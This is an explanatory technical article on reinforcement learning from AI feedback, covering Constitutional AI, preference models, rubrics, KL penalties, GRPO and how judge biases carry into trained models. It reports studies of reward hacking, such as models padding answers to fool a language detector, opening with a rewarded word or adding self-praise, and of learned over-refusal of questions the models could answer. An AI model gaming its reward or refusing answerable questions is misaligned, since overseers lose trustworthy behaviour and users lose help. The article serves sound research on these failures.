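# How judge biases and the wording of principles affect models trained on AI feedback

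## Training a model on another model's judgments

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using a second language model's judgments about which answers are better. The second model is called the judge. Developers usually give the judge written instructions, called principles, about what counts as better behaviour. The full set of principles is called a constitution. RLAIF grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters make these judgments.

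Suppose a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model in training writes two answers: (A) recommends an app for the job, and (B) calls the idea an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The judge receives the request and both answers, along with a principle under which it should pick the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". If the judge puts 95% of its probability on (B), to use an illustrative figure, training shifts the first model's weights so that answers like (B) become more likely and answers like (A) less likely, on this prompt and, if all goes well, on prompts not used in training. The request and principle come from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the method at Anthropic.

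No person checks the individual verdicts, so if the judge is biased towards whichever answer comes first in its prompt, towards longer answers, or towards text like its own, that bias enters the training data. So does the effect of a principle that the judge interprets differently from what its author meant. Researchers can measure how such a flaw changes the verdicts by running the judge a second time on a fixed set of answers, but to measure how it changes the trained model they need a second training run and tests on new prompts. Transmission is the share of the change in the verdicts that reappears in the trained model. Researchers have measured effects on verdicts far more often than transmission, and a large effect on verdicts does not necessarily mean a large effect on the model.

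### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues started from a model that they had trained only for helpfulness, using human feedback. Such a model tends to go along with harmful requests. They then trained a harmless version in two stages, without collecting any human labels about harm.

In the supervised stage, the helpful model first answers a prompt written to provoke bad behaviour. Bai and colleagues then append an instruction to list the ways the answer is harmful, and sample a critique from the model. Next, they append an instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and sample a revision. A critique instruction and its matching revision instruction make up a principle. The researchers wrote 16 principles, many of them similar in meaning, and say they chose them in an ad hoc way. Each prompt gets four revisions, each using a principle drawn at random. Of the 182,831 prompts,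 people wrote 42,496 and a language model wrote the rest.

The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, skipping them made no noticeable difference to the harmlessness scores. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model by continuing its training on the revisions, mixing in ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful.

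In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt and the judge compares them. The judge was typically a pretrained model with no training as an assistant. Its prompt always gave the conversation, one principle, the two options marked (A) and (B), and then the words "The answer is:". The researchers took the probabilities the judge assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next text and rescaled them to sum to one. They wrote another 16 principles for this stage, worded as instructions for choosing between answers, and again drew one at random for each comparison. This produced 182,831 verdicts about harm. They trained a preference model on these verdicts and 135,296 comparisons in which people had picked the more helpful answer, then used its scores as the reward, so only the harmlessness half of the objective came from AI feedback.

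Crowdworkers found the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human harm labels. Bai and colleagues note that this comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the raters were told to prefer answers that explain an objection over answers that dodge the question, while the instructions behind the older human labels probably rewarded dodging. They also found that too much training made the model preachy, and that it added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to most hostile prompts. Rewriting some principles seemed to help, judging from the samples they read.

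### From a verdict to a reward

A verdict compares two answers, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer separately. The original solution is the preference model. It is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score, and developers fit it so that the scores reproduce the judge's choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, write as

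$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers and $r$ is the score. Only the gap between two scores matters. A verdict of 95% for one answer corresponds to a gap of about 2.9, a verdict of 99% to 4.6, and a verdict of 60% to only 0.4.

The judge's confidence matters as well as its choice. When Bai and colleagues let the judge reason step by step before answering, its probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, and the models trained on them gave more extreme responses. Limiting every label to between 40% and 60% gave better results. Without the reasoning step, the judge's raw probabilities worked much better than the same verdicts rounded to 0 or 1. These comparisons are early evidence that changing the labels can change the trained model even when the judge's preferred answer stays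 the same, although Bai and colleagues report them as a qualitative impression, without numbers.

Another route drops the preference model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, worked at Google and noticed that a preference model goes stale: it learns from answers that the model wrote before training, and as training proceeds the answers look less and less like those. In direct scoring the judge instead rates each new answer from 1 to 10 while training runs. The reward is the expected rating and not the single most likely one:

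$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid x,y)$$

If the judge gives probability 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. Lee and colleagues then rescaled it to lie between −1 and 1. The judge sees one answer at a time, so answer order can't affect the score, but the wording of the scale matters more (for summaries, 1 meant "awful" and 10 a perfect summary). They used the same small judge to train one summarizer directly on these scores and another through a preference model. Human raters preferred the first to a baseline 74% of the time, and the second 68% of the time. The baseline had been fine-tuned on example summaries without reinforcement learning. Both summarizers did well partly because their summaries were longer, and correcting for length lowers the figures to 65% and 59%.

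Rubrics are the most recent of the main routes. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, often written for one prompt. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Its items include that the answer names exactly five, that each comes from a different culture and period, and that the writing avoids irrelevant detail. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong model write 7 to 20 such items for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, working from a reference answer. In their explicit version the judge checks each item separately, and the reward is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies:

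$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

$c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria had weight 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, so an answer that meets one essential and one optional criterion but misses an important one scores 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole list and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did better overall, which suggests that hand-set weights are a weak point of the method.

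Gunjal and colleagues measured how much rubrics help the trained model. In one experiment, they trained on medical prompts and tested on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria supplied by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when the training judge had no rubric and 35.9% when it had one. However, the rubric writer had seen reference answers, which the rubric-free judge had not. Rubrics written without reference answers gave 32.0%, and showing the judge a reference answer instead of a rubric gave 31.7%. In their main HealthBench results, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was both the judge in training and the grader of the final test, which makes those results harder to interpret. A multiple-choice science test avoided this problem and showed a smaller relative gain of 7%.

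Constitutions and rubrics are similar. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats them as one kind of object, with constitutions being general and rubrics fitted to a prompt. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) turns a constitution into a rubric. It splits the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models into separately scored criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and uses AI feedback to set the initial weights. *Focal Reward* (2026) isolates the choice of how to combine criteria by holding the rubric and the judge fixed while the weighting changes during training.

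The three systems differ in a shared set of design choices, and a judge's bias or a reworded principle can affect the trained model through each choice.

| Choice | Bai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Gunjal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Pretrained model, or a helpful assistant when it reasons first | PaLM 2, large or extra-small | GPT-4o-mini |
| Prompt template | Multiple choice, with worked examples | Choice between "1" and "2", or a rating from 1 to 10 | Item-by-item check, or a rating from 1 to 10 |
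| Answer order | One comparison per prompt | Both orders, averaged; none in direct scoring | None: one answer at a time |
| Text of the criteria | 16 short principles | A brief or detailed task description | 7 to 20 items for each prompt |
| Sampling of the criteria | One principle at random per comparison | Same description throughout a task | Every item, every time |
| Aggregation | Preference model fitted to all verdicts | Preference model, or expected rating | Weighted share, or the judge's overall rating |

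### From a reward to a changed model

A model that maximizes reward and nothing else will find whatever the judge overrates. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the model as it stood before this stage of training. With $\pi$ for the trained model (also called the policy) and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting point, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

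The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that the starting model would rarely have written. Raising the weight β keeps the trained model closer to the starting model, even when the judge prefers other answers, while a β near zero makes training depend almost entirely on the reward. Lee and colleagues used 0.05, in a slight variant of this formula. Even so, their trained models' summaries often ended with stray full stops or spaces. The researchers suspected that the models had learned to add these to gain reward, and removed them before human raters saw the summaries.

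The objective leaves open how to improve the model step by step. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the most common method in the table of rubric systems that Shan and Shao compiled. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt (Gunjal and colleagues used 16), the judge scores them all, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average, in units of the group's spread:

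$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Four answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 have advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Rewards of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 give the same advantages, because dividing by the spread removes the difference in scale. Lambert notes that this gives extra weight to prompts on which the answers hardly differ. Some developers leave out the division for that reason, though the model may then learn less from hard prompts where only one or two answers succeed.

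### Human and AI feedback compared

Lee and colleagues ran the experiment that did most to establish AI feedback as a substitute for human raters, though it is now mainly of historical interest because its models are several generations old. They trained small PaLM 2 models on either human preferences or the judgments of a large PaLM 2 model, then asked people to rank the models' answers. In summarization, raters preferred the model trained on AI feedback to the baseline 71% of the time, and the model trained on human feedback beat the same baseline 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the two kinds of model tied in direct comparison. AI feedback did better on harmlessness, where raters judged 88% of its model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for the baseline.

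Length accounts for part of the gain in summarization. The baseline's summaries averaged 132 characters, while those of the two trained models averaged 164 and 161. After a statistical correction for length, the trained models' win rates drop to 59% and 61%, and the two remain tied.

In one summarization experiment, a preference model's accuracy on a set of comparisons was a poor guide to how good the model trained with it would be. On human comparisons held back for testing, the preference model trained on AI verdicts agreed with people 74.2% of the time, and the one trained on human choices agreed 79.3% of the time. This five-point gap led to no visible difference when people compared the models trained with them. The accuracy test favoured the human-trained preference model, which had learned from the same kind of labels.

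### AI feedback in 2026

Lambert calls RLAIF a default method in the research literature on this stage of training, and its low price is much of the reason. One human comparison costs a dollar or more, while a judgment from a capable model costs less than a cent. Judge models now commonly write out their reasoning before choosing, whereas Bai and colleagues mostly used the probability of a single answer letter.

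Anthropic's constitution was originally a list of standalone principles. The version published in January 2026 explains at length the reasons for the behaviour it describes. Claude uses this text to produce several kinds of training data for later models, including rankings of possible responses, which are AI feedback in the original sense. OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and OpenAI has also trained reasoning models to refer to written safety policies. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still lists preference selection among the tasks of its human crowdworkers, and Lambert reports that companies often regard human data as a major competitive advantage.

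Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise and more bias. Random disagreements among raters partly cancel out over many thousands of comparisons. A mistake that a judge makes every time does not cancel out, and a preference model or a GRPO update treats it as a real preference.

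## How a judge's error reaches the trained model

Transmission compares two changes. Suppose a reworded principle leads a judge to choose the answer containing an apology 10 percentage points more often than before. Developers train one model on the old verdicts and another on the new ones, and on prompts that neither model has seen, the second model apologizes 4 points more often. Transmission is then 4/10, or 0.4:

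$$T = \frac{\text{change in the trained model's behaviour on new prompts}}{\text{change in the judge's verdicts}}$$

A value of 0 means that the change in the verdicts had no effect on new prompts, and a value above 1 means that training amplified it. T can differ between large and small errors. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models on trivia questions with graders (anything that supplies the reward, whether a judge or an answer key) that wrongly rejected right answers to certain kinds of question. When the graders rejected 80% of those right answers, the trained models' refusals on new questions of the same kind rose by 39 points, compared with only 10 points when they rejected 50%.

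Training first changes the model's behavior on the training prompts, and some of that change then carries over to new prompts. A model can memorize a rewarded mistake for one training question and never repeat it elsewhere, so testing on training prompts can greatly overstate how much the judge's errors affect the model's answers to new prompts.

### Random and systematic errors

A judge's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is good. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call all other errors systematic. To explain how these errors reach the trained model, it helps to divide them further. Some depend on a feature of the answer, such as a stock phrase, which the model can add or drop on any question. Others depend on the kind of question, as when a judge marks down correct answers on one topic but accepts them on another.

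Random errors weaken the reward signal. Let ρ⁺ be the share of bad answers that the judge accepts and ρ⁻ the share of good answers that it rejects. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection 0, a good answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a bad one earns ρ⁺, so the gap between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A judge that accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones gives bad answers an average reward of 0.2 and good ones 0.9. The gap between them, J, is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning as long as J is positive. In one experiment it covers, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (7B) still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test. With clean rewards, it reached 76%.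 But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, where J is still 0.4, so J alone doesn't determine the outcome.

Egashira and colleagues planted systematic errors in a program that checks sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the program rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format, the models stopped using the format and caught up later. In a more extreme version, the program rejected every correct answer in English. One model switched to Chinese, and the other padded its answers with repeated English words, which made the language detector misclassify them. Both models kept improving at arithmetic.

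Wrongly accepted answers did more damage. One version of the program accepted any answer containing "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly, but its accuracy levelled off at about 64%, compared with about 86% after clean training. When the accepted word was "python", the model began writing code and making up the output, and its accuracy fell below 1%.

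The two words differ in how good the answers containing them are. Egashira and colleagues measured this as the average true advantage of answers that contain the trigger. Triggers that were common at the start and went with bad answers caused a collapse. Common triggers that went with good answers caused a plateau, and rare triggers that went with bad answers tended to die out. The error rate before training was a poor predictor of how good the trained model would be. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, yet it produced worse models.

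These experiments measure effects on the trained model, but they use a checking program instead of a language model that reads principles. They also leave out errors that depend on the type of question. A model can change whether it answers a question, even though it can't choose which questions it gets.

### What a fair test needs

Measuring how much of a judge's error reaches the trained model requires several training runs per judge, differing only in their random seed, because a single run can be misleading. Yue and Vance trained five Llama models with the same judge at the same strictness, and the models lost between 10% and 68% of one category of answers.

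The evaluator has to be independent of the training judge, or the same bias can distort both the training and the test. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for self-praise to a judge's scores. The model trained with the bonus scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, while a model trained without it scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, the self-praising model scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the model's new habits happened to suit that evaluator.

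A fair test also needs a control with the same number of random errors. Suppose a judge that favours flattery gets 20% of its comparisons wrong. A model trained on its verdicts will be worse than one trained on perfect verdicts, but so will a model trained on verdicts with a random 20% wrong. The effect of the judge's bias towards flattery is only the difference between the model trained on its verdicts and the model trained on random errors.

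Gupta and Joshi's reporting protocol includes tracking a trusted reward alongside the training reward, breaking results down by category and using more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in their review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model.

An early experiment shows how hard it is to meet these conditions. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* whether training with a more consistent reward model produces a better model. They gave reward models pairs of similar-looking questions with different right answers, such as one about additive primary colours and one about subtractive ones. Standard reward models gave the matching answer the higher score 53.6% of the time, barely better than chance. Fine-tuning on such pairs raised this to 64.2%, but accuracy on ordinary comparisons rose by only one point.

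They then trained one LLaMA-7B model with each kind of reward model. Human raters scored the answers' usefulness at 57.8% with the more consistent reward model and 50.9% with the standard one, while relevance and factual accuracy hardly changed. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks graded by GPT-4, the single-turn score rose from 3.44 to 3.89 out of 10. The human raters were independent of both reward models, which is a strength. But only one model was trained with each reward model, so the gain could be partly due to the random seed. The preferences also came from people, not from an AI judge.

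### A small preference under a KL penalty

For an error tied to a feature of the answer, the mathematics of the KL penalty gives a prediction. Liu, Shi and Sun state the exact solution of the penalized objective. The best trained model takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by the exponential of the reward over β:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

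Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Now let the reward be the answer's quality q plus a bonus b if the answer has some feature, such as a closing offer of further help. To get the odds of the feature, add up the probabilities of all answers that have it and divide by the total for those that lack it. Z(x) appears in both sums and cancels. Each answer with the feature carries the same extra factor exp(b/β), which comes out of the sum:

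$$\text{odds}_{\text{with bonus}} = e^{\,b/\beta} \times \text{odds}_{\text{without bonus}}$$

The odds on the right are those of a model trained by the same judge with the bonus removed. If the feature is unrelated to quality, training without the bonus doesn't change the feature's odds, so the starting model's odds can be used instead.

If a judge picks the answer with the feature 60% of the time when only one of two equally good answers has it, the Bradley–Terry model gives b = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers have the feature, which is odds of 0.25. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds by 1.5, to 0.375, and the share rises to 27%. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, which raises them to 14.4 and the share to about 94%.

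The judge's verdicts moved 10 points from an even split in both cases. The trained model moved 7 points in one and 74 in the other, so transmission is 0.7 or 7.4 depending only on β. The same calculation for other judges, again starting from a share of 20%, gives:

| β | Judge picks the feature 55% of the time | 60% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 27% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 65% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 94% | over 99.9% |
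| 0.05 | 93% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The solution also covers errors unrelated to any feature. If a judge adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt, Z(x) cancels that amount and the trained model is unaffected. Random errors shrink the average score gap between good and bad answers to J times its original size. This has the same effect as dividing β by J, so the trained model stays closer to its starting point. This agrees with Gupta and Joshi, who note that longer training under a KL penalty does not necessarily make up for random errors.

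These figures rest on strong assumptions. The formula gives the end point of perfect optimization, and real training runs stop well before it. It also assumes the reward is on the Bradley–Terry scale, where a gap of one unit corresponds to a 73% probability of preferring the response with the higher reward. Developers who rescale the reward also change b. In the direct scoring that Lee and colleagues used, ratings from 1 to 10 become rewards from −1 to 1, so a judge that rated a feature half a point too high would add about 0.11 to the reward. With their β of 0.05, that would still multiply the odds by about nine. Finally, the formula assumes the bonus is the same on new prompts as on the training prompts, but a preference model fitted to a limited set of verdicts may not have learned it that consistently.

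### GRPO and nearly tied answers

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a judge's leniency has no effect if it is equal for every answer, and neither does stretching the scale. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves both facts and works out an awkward consequence for groups whose rewards are almost tied.

Say the judge gives seven of eight answers 0.70, and the eighth gets 0.71 because it has a feature that the judge slightly overrates. The mean is 0.70125 and the standard deviation about 0.0035. The eighth answer's advantage is 2.47, and each of the others has −0.35. These are exactly the advantages that one right answer would receive among seven wrong ones. A bonus of 0.001 would give almost the same numbers, until it became as small as the constant that most implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing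 by zero. (The figures use the sample standard deviation; the population version gives 2.65 and −0.38.)

The bonus has little effect when the answers differ in quality. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 have a standard deviation of about 0.16, so adding 0.01 to one of the middle two raises its advantage from 0 to only about 0.05. A slight bias therefore matters mainly on prompts where the judge would otherwise give all the answers the same score. Coarse scales, such as whole-number ratings, make these ties more common.

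The division also magnifies random noise in the scores. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that doubles when the variance of the rewards halves. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division improved results when the rewards were noisy and close together. Noise partly averages out over many prompts because it favours a different kind of answer each time, but a bonus of 0.01 for the same feature pushes the model towards that feature in every tied group.

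Under GRPO, the KL penalty limits the effect of a judge's bias less than the exponential formula suggests. If the judge adds b = 0.01 to the reward of answers with a certain feature, and β = 0.1, the formula predicts that the share of answers with that feature will rise from 20% to less than 22%. But GRPO divides reward differences by the standard deviation of rewards in the group, which in effect replaces b with b divided by that standard deviation. In a group of eight answers whose rewards differ only because of the feature, this ratio is about 1.9 or more for any b well above the small constant in the denominator.

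### Planted biases and the time they take

Wang and colleagues ran a nearly direct test of the feature bonus. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, a second checked it for a single feature, and the reward was the first judge's score, plus 0.5 if the feature was present. Depending on the run, the feature was particular words, a fixed output format, phrases of blessing or explicit self-praise. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B with GRPO eight times, once for each feature on each of two prompt sets, one for instruction following and one for health questions.

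The trained model adopted the planted feature in six of the eight runs. The researchers defined onset as the step at which the feature had become common among high-scoring answers and the biased reward had diverged from the clean one. Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. On the instruction-following prompts, it came at step 116 for the rewarded words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise.

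That order matches how the features related to success before the bias took hold. Over the first 60 steps, the odds of the rewarded words appearing were 1.09 times as high in successful answers as in failed ones, while the odds of self-praise were only 0.53 times as high. A feature that goes with good answers spreads while the model is learning the task, which gives the bonus more examples to act on. The exponential formula doesn't account for this delay, because a feature's link to quality doesn't change the multiplier.

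Rarity probably explains the two runs in which nothing happened. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model didn't find the bonus in the time available because blessings are too rare in instruction following and the special format is too rare in health answers. A feature that appears in one answer in 10,000 will be missing from nearly every group of eight or sixteen, and GRPO can't reinforce an answer that the model never writes. The formula would still predict a large rise eventually. Each setting had one main run, and all used the same model and judge, so the exact steps are less reliable than the order.

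### What carried over in 814 training runs

Yue and Vance have the most detailed measurements of how what a model learns from its grader carries over to new questions. Their models answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer scores 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. With an accurate grader, answering therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know" only if the model is right more than half the time.

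The researchers trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in a total of 814 runs. Each run used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from one of three public question sets, with eight sampled answers per question and a KL weight of 0.2. After each run, they tested the model on about 750 other questions.

The graders included an answer key and five open judge models about the same size as the trained models. These judges received only the question and the proposed answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was a much stronger judge, and in other runs one of the small judges also received the reference answer. Yue and Vance built more graders by copying a judge's verdicts and changing a few while leaving the rest fixed.

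Each small judge gives a probability that the answer is correct. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, and the models trained on its verdicts learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds. At their "35% cut", a judge accepts 35% of the untrained model's answers. At the "key-matched cut", it accepts as many answers as are correct according to the answer key.

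#### Wrong answers stay with their questions

When a judge accepts a wrong answer, the model tends to memorize it for that question only. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained more often than other judges did, by 34 points. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over.

A cleaner test used a grader whose errors followed no pattern. It accepted a wrong answer whenever a hash, an effectively random number computed from the question and answer, fell within a fixed 35% of possible values. After a model was trained with this grader, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions and 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, which is the rate expected by chance.

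Graders' correct knowledge also carried over poorly to the trained models. Yue and Vance compared models trained with the three best-informed graders (the answer key, Sonnet and the judge shown the reference) to models that had learned from no outside information. The models trained with informed graders answered between 0.4 and 1.2 more questions correctly per hundred new questions. A reward can only select among answers that the model already gives, and the model has no grader to rely on when it answers a new question.

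Patterns that a model can recognize in a new question or in its own answer carried over much better. The table gives the effect on new questions divided by the effect on training questions, with both models pooled. This ratio measures only the second step of transmission, from training questions to new ones.

| What the grader rewarded or rejected | Share of the effect found on new questions |
|---|---|
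| Wrong answers picked by a hash | 0.01 |
| Right answers rejected on questions picked by a hash | −0.05 |
| Wrong answers that one judge accepts | 0.09 |
| Right answers that a strict judge rejects | 0.17–0.27 |
| Wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 |
| Wrong answers of five words or more | 0.67 |
| Right answers to eight recognizable kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

The form of rewarded answers carried over to new questions even when their content did not. In all eight runs, a grader that rewarded long answers made the model's answers to new questions longer.

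#### Twelve verdicts about capitals

Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, on a list that Yue and Vance wrote. None of the questions about these capitals appeared in training. After training with the Qwen judge at the 35% cut, the model replied "I don't know" to 98% of them. It still answered 99% of the questions about the capitals of present-day states.

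Only 17 of the 750 training questions were about the capital of a former state. The untrained model answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. It had not rated them as wrong, but this cutoff required a probability above 0.98 that an answer was correct. For example, the judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic.

GRPO's arithmetic helps to explain how so few verdicts could matter. Take a group with seven answers of "Rome" and one "I don't know". If the judge accepts "Rome", the rewards are seven 1s and a 0.5, and "I don't know" gets an advantage of about −2.5. If the judge rejects "Rome", the rewards are seven 0s and a 0.5, and the advantage becomes about +2.5. One changed verdict flips the largest push in the group. (If all eight answers are "Rome", the rewards tie and the model learns nothing from that group.)

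A strict grader makes a model refuse more questions of every kind, so strictness may explain part of the 98%. To test this, Yue and Vance trained control models on the answer key, adding random rejections until the models said "I don't know" as often as those trained by the judges. The Llama controls refused 50% of the questions about former-state capitals, compared with 89–98% for Llama models trained by four different judges at the 35% cut. For Qwen, the control refused 19% and the models trained by the judges refused 53–82%. About half of Llama's loss could therefore come from strictness alone.

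The key-matched cut separates the two causes better. In that cut, Llama lost 4–5% of the former-state capitals when rejections were random. It lost 42% and 38% with two of the four judges, but only 3% and 7% with the other two.

To show that the twelve verdicts on former-state answers were the cause, the researchers replaced the Qwen judge in training with a copy of its rejections at the key-matched cut, changing only those twelve verdicts. Llama refused an average of 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted (0%, 1% and 13% in three runs) and 90% when all twelve were rejected (79%, 93% and 100%). Both kinds of model said "I don't know" to only 6–8% of the general test questions, so someone checking only the overall refusal rate would have seen nothing unusual.

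An earlier version at the 35% cut used copies of another judge's verdicts and varied the number of rejections:

| Rejected, of the twelve | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

For Llama, the first four rejections changed a third of the verdicts on this kind of question and raised refusals by 54 points, a transmission of about 1.6. The last four raised refusals by 6 points, a transmission of about 0.2. These figures are averages of two runs. The 1.6 estimate is very rough because the refusal rates in the two Llama runs with no rejections were 9% and 54%.

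The placement of the rejections mattered more than their number. When Yue and Vance moved the same number of rejections to questions picked by a hash, Llama refused 95% of questions about the capitals of former states and 60% of those about present-day ones. When they moved the rejections to whole categories of question that didn't involve capitals, it refused almost no questions about capitals.

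#### From a tendency to a rule

The trained models often distinguished more sharply between former-state and present-day capitals than their judges did. At the 35% cut, the judge OLMo-2-13B rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former-state capitals and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama models trained on its verdicts refused 89% and 5%, respectively. At the key-matched cut, the same judge rejected 44% of the former-state answers, but the models trained on its verdicts refused only 7%. A judge's rejection rate on fixed answers to one kind of question can therefore be a poor estimate of how often the trained model will refuse such questions, and it can be too high or too low.

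The models could still produce the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" in the trained models' answers, those trained by the four judges at the 35% cut gave the right capital for 95% (Llama) and 90% (Qwen) of the former-state questions they had refused.

The loss did not show in the overall refusal rate. Across all the new questions, the strict judges' models refused 25.5% of known answers, and models trained with random rejections refused 26.6%. The strict judges changed which questions the models refused without making them refuse more. Counting a judge's rejections for each kind of question before training gives some warning of which kinds the model will refuse. For Llama at the 35% cut, ranking ten kinds of question by this count roughly matched their ranking by later refusals (a rank correlation of 0.65). At the key-matched cut, where refusals were rare, the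 correlation was 0.14.

The same thing happened with questions of the form "In what country is X?". Yue and Vance picked this category from the rejections in training and a handful of test examples, then checked it on fresh questions. They counted only questions that the untrained model had answered correctly almost every time. Llama models trained with strict judges refused to answer 83% of these, compared with 42% for models trained with equally strict random rejections and 3% for models trained with the answer key. For Qwen, the figures were 52%, 27% and 4%.

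#### Voting among judges and among the model's own answers

A majority vote of the five small judges did not help. Set to the same strictness, it rejected eleven of the twelve former-state answers for Qwen and ten for Llama, and the trained models refused 85% and 95% of the unseen capitals, respectively. The judges make the same mistakes. When one judge rejected a right answer on this question set, at least two of three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that combining judges reduces the biases specific to one judge but not those they share.

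Better-informed judges avoided the problem. Models trained with Sonnet as the judge, or with the judge that was shown the reference answer and used its usual threshold, never refused to name a capital they had known.

A grader with no outside knowledge also did well. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model and treated the most common one as correct if at least 20 samples agreed. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average, models trained this way came within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key on a 100-point scale of true reward, and they refused 9–11% of the questions about former-state capitals. The method was 3.4 points worse in the one combination where the untrained model was badly overconfident.

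#### How far the results reach

These results are for short factual answers from models with 7–8B parameters. Yue and Vance trained them with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In 446 further runs with three smaller models, the judges' rejections also carried over, but more weakly. The main comparisons had one to six runs for each combination of grader, model and question set, and both lost categories came from the same question set.

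The finding that the models kept their knowledge depends on the KL penalty. With it, 8–17% of the answers to new questions differed from the untrained model's. Without it, 22–94% differed, and in two Llama runs with a lenient judge, accuracy fell from about 75% to 39%.

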